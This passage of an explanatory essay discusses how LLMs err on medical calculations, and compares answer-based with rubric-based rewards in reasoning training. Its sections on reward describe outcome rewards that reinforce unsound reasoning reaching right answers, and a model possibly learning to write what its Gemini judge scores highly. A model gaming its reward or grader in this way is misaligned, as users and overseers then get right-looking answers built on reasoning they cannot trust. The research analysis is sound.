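One of the program errors was a text-matching bug. To convert a dose of hydrocortisone into dexamethasone, the program first searched the drug's name for "cortisone". "Hydrocortisone" contains that word, so the program treated it as cortisone, which is weaker, and gave 4.89 mg instead of the answer key's 6.03 mg. (The standard conversion gives 6.11 mg, so the key appears to round too early.) The eight test cases had not exposed the bug. The bug would affect every patient on hydrocortisone, but a programmer has to fix it only once, whereas a model can misread each new set of notes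 in a new way.

The division into 80 and 66 is imprecise. When Zhong and colleagues gave the programs the correct inputs, only about 56 cases failed, so at least ten of the 66 "program" errors involve programs that work with those inputs. Perhaps the model extracted the right value in a form that the program could not handle.

The analysis also covers only wrong answers, so it misses any misread inputs in cases where the final answer was scored as correct. The model extracted 97.47% of the inputs correctly, and a calculator takes six on average. If the errors were independent, about 156 cases would contain at least one, almost twice the 80 that Zhong and colleagues found. The errors may have clustered in a few difficult cases, or some cases with a wrong input may still have been scored as correct.

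Running code does not help if the model has misunderstood the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested a method in which the model writes and runs code in several rounds. On a problem about how many hours a week someone spends writing to pen pals, this method gave 6 instead of 3 in all eight trials, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave the right answer every time.

### Rewarding answers or reasoning

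Lookups and programs don't change the model itself. Developers can also train it to reason better, but they have to decide what to reward. In a training example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model subtracted 90 from 60 to get −30 pages, dropped the minus sign, and divided the remaining 120 pages by 30. Its answer, four hours, is right. A reward for right answers gives this solution the same score as a flawless one.

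Wen and colleagues argue that such rewards still favour sound reasoning. In the training method they analyse, a model writes a group of solutions to one question. Each solution earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the solutions that beat the group's average more likely. Let p be the share of sound solutions, α the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, so the two kinds of solution differ from it by

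sound: (1 − p)(α − β)

unsound: −p(α − β)

The actual method also divides by the spread of the rewards, which does not change the signs. When α > β, sound solutions receive above-average rewards and become more common.

With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41. Sound solutions average 0.49 above this, and unsound ones average 0.21 below it. But an unsound solution that happens to reach the right answer receives a reward of 1, which is 0.59 above the average and the same as a sound solution with the right answer receives. Training on answers therefore discourages unsound reasoning in general but still reinforces solutions like the one about Jo's book.

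The method also stops improving the reasoning once every answer in a group is right, because no solution then scores above the average. Wen and colleagues found that after 400 training steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. But at the median question, only about 70% of the right answers had reasoning that their judge approved. The true share could be lower, because this same DeepSeek judge accepted 92% of the altered solutions in the later audit.

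A wide tolerance weakens the argument further, because it raises β. The 5% rule accepts answers that use Katz's coefficient in the Hillier equation at all but extreme glucose levels, so for most patients β is almost as high as α, and the right formula earns barely more reward. If the wrong formula is also easier to calculate, β could exceed α, and training would make the mistake more common.

Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, trained models on computer-generated medical cases and rewarded only the final answer, allowing a 1% error for formulas. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters improved from 25.4% to 40.8% on their test, while a smaller one improved only from 13.1% to 15.6%. They report a dramatic fall in formula errors and some reduction in extraction and arithmetic errors, but they give no counts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better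 reasoning.

Mang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking rubric for each of about 9,000 mathematics problems, with criteria that any valid method could meet. The researchers trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 using these rubrics, and used its scores as the reward. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with the answer-trained copy whose faults they had catalogued.

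| | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024, AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the outcome | 67 | 118 |

Sudden jumps to the answer fell by 71%. Harmless slips became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Of the solutions to which the scoring model gave full marks, 17.6% were still false positives.

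Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the scoring model and judged the final results, so the trained model may have learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no such bias. They could not tell whether the gain came from the rubrics or from Gemini's help in general, because they did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics. The unsound solutions that Gemini failed to catch at 1,024 attempts probably do not explain the gain, because the copy trained on answers produced more unsound solutions and so had more chances to benefit from Gemini's errors.

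These results are compatible with the theorem of Wen and colleagues, who proved that rewarding answers pushes reasoning in the right direction, but not that it does so as much as other rewards could. Rewarding the steps may also make a model rely on them more. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained one chess model with rewards for checkable reasoning and another with a more standard method. When they altered the written analysis, the first model changed its choice of move much more often.

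Medical calculation could use the same kind of reward without a rubric or a large judge. A program that generates a patient's case already has the correct formula, inputs and answer, so it could reward a model separately for getting each one right.
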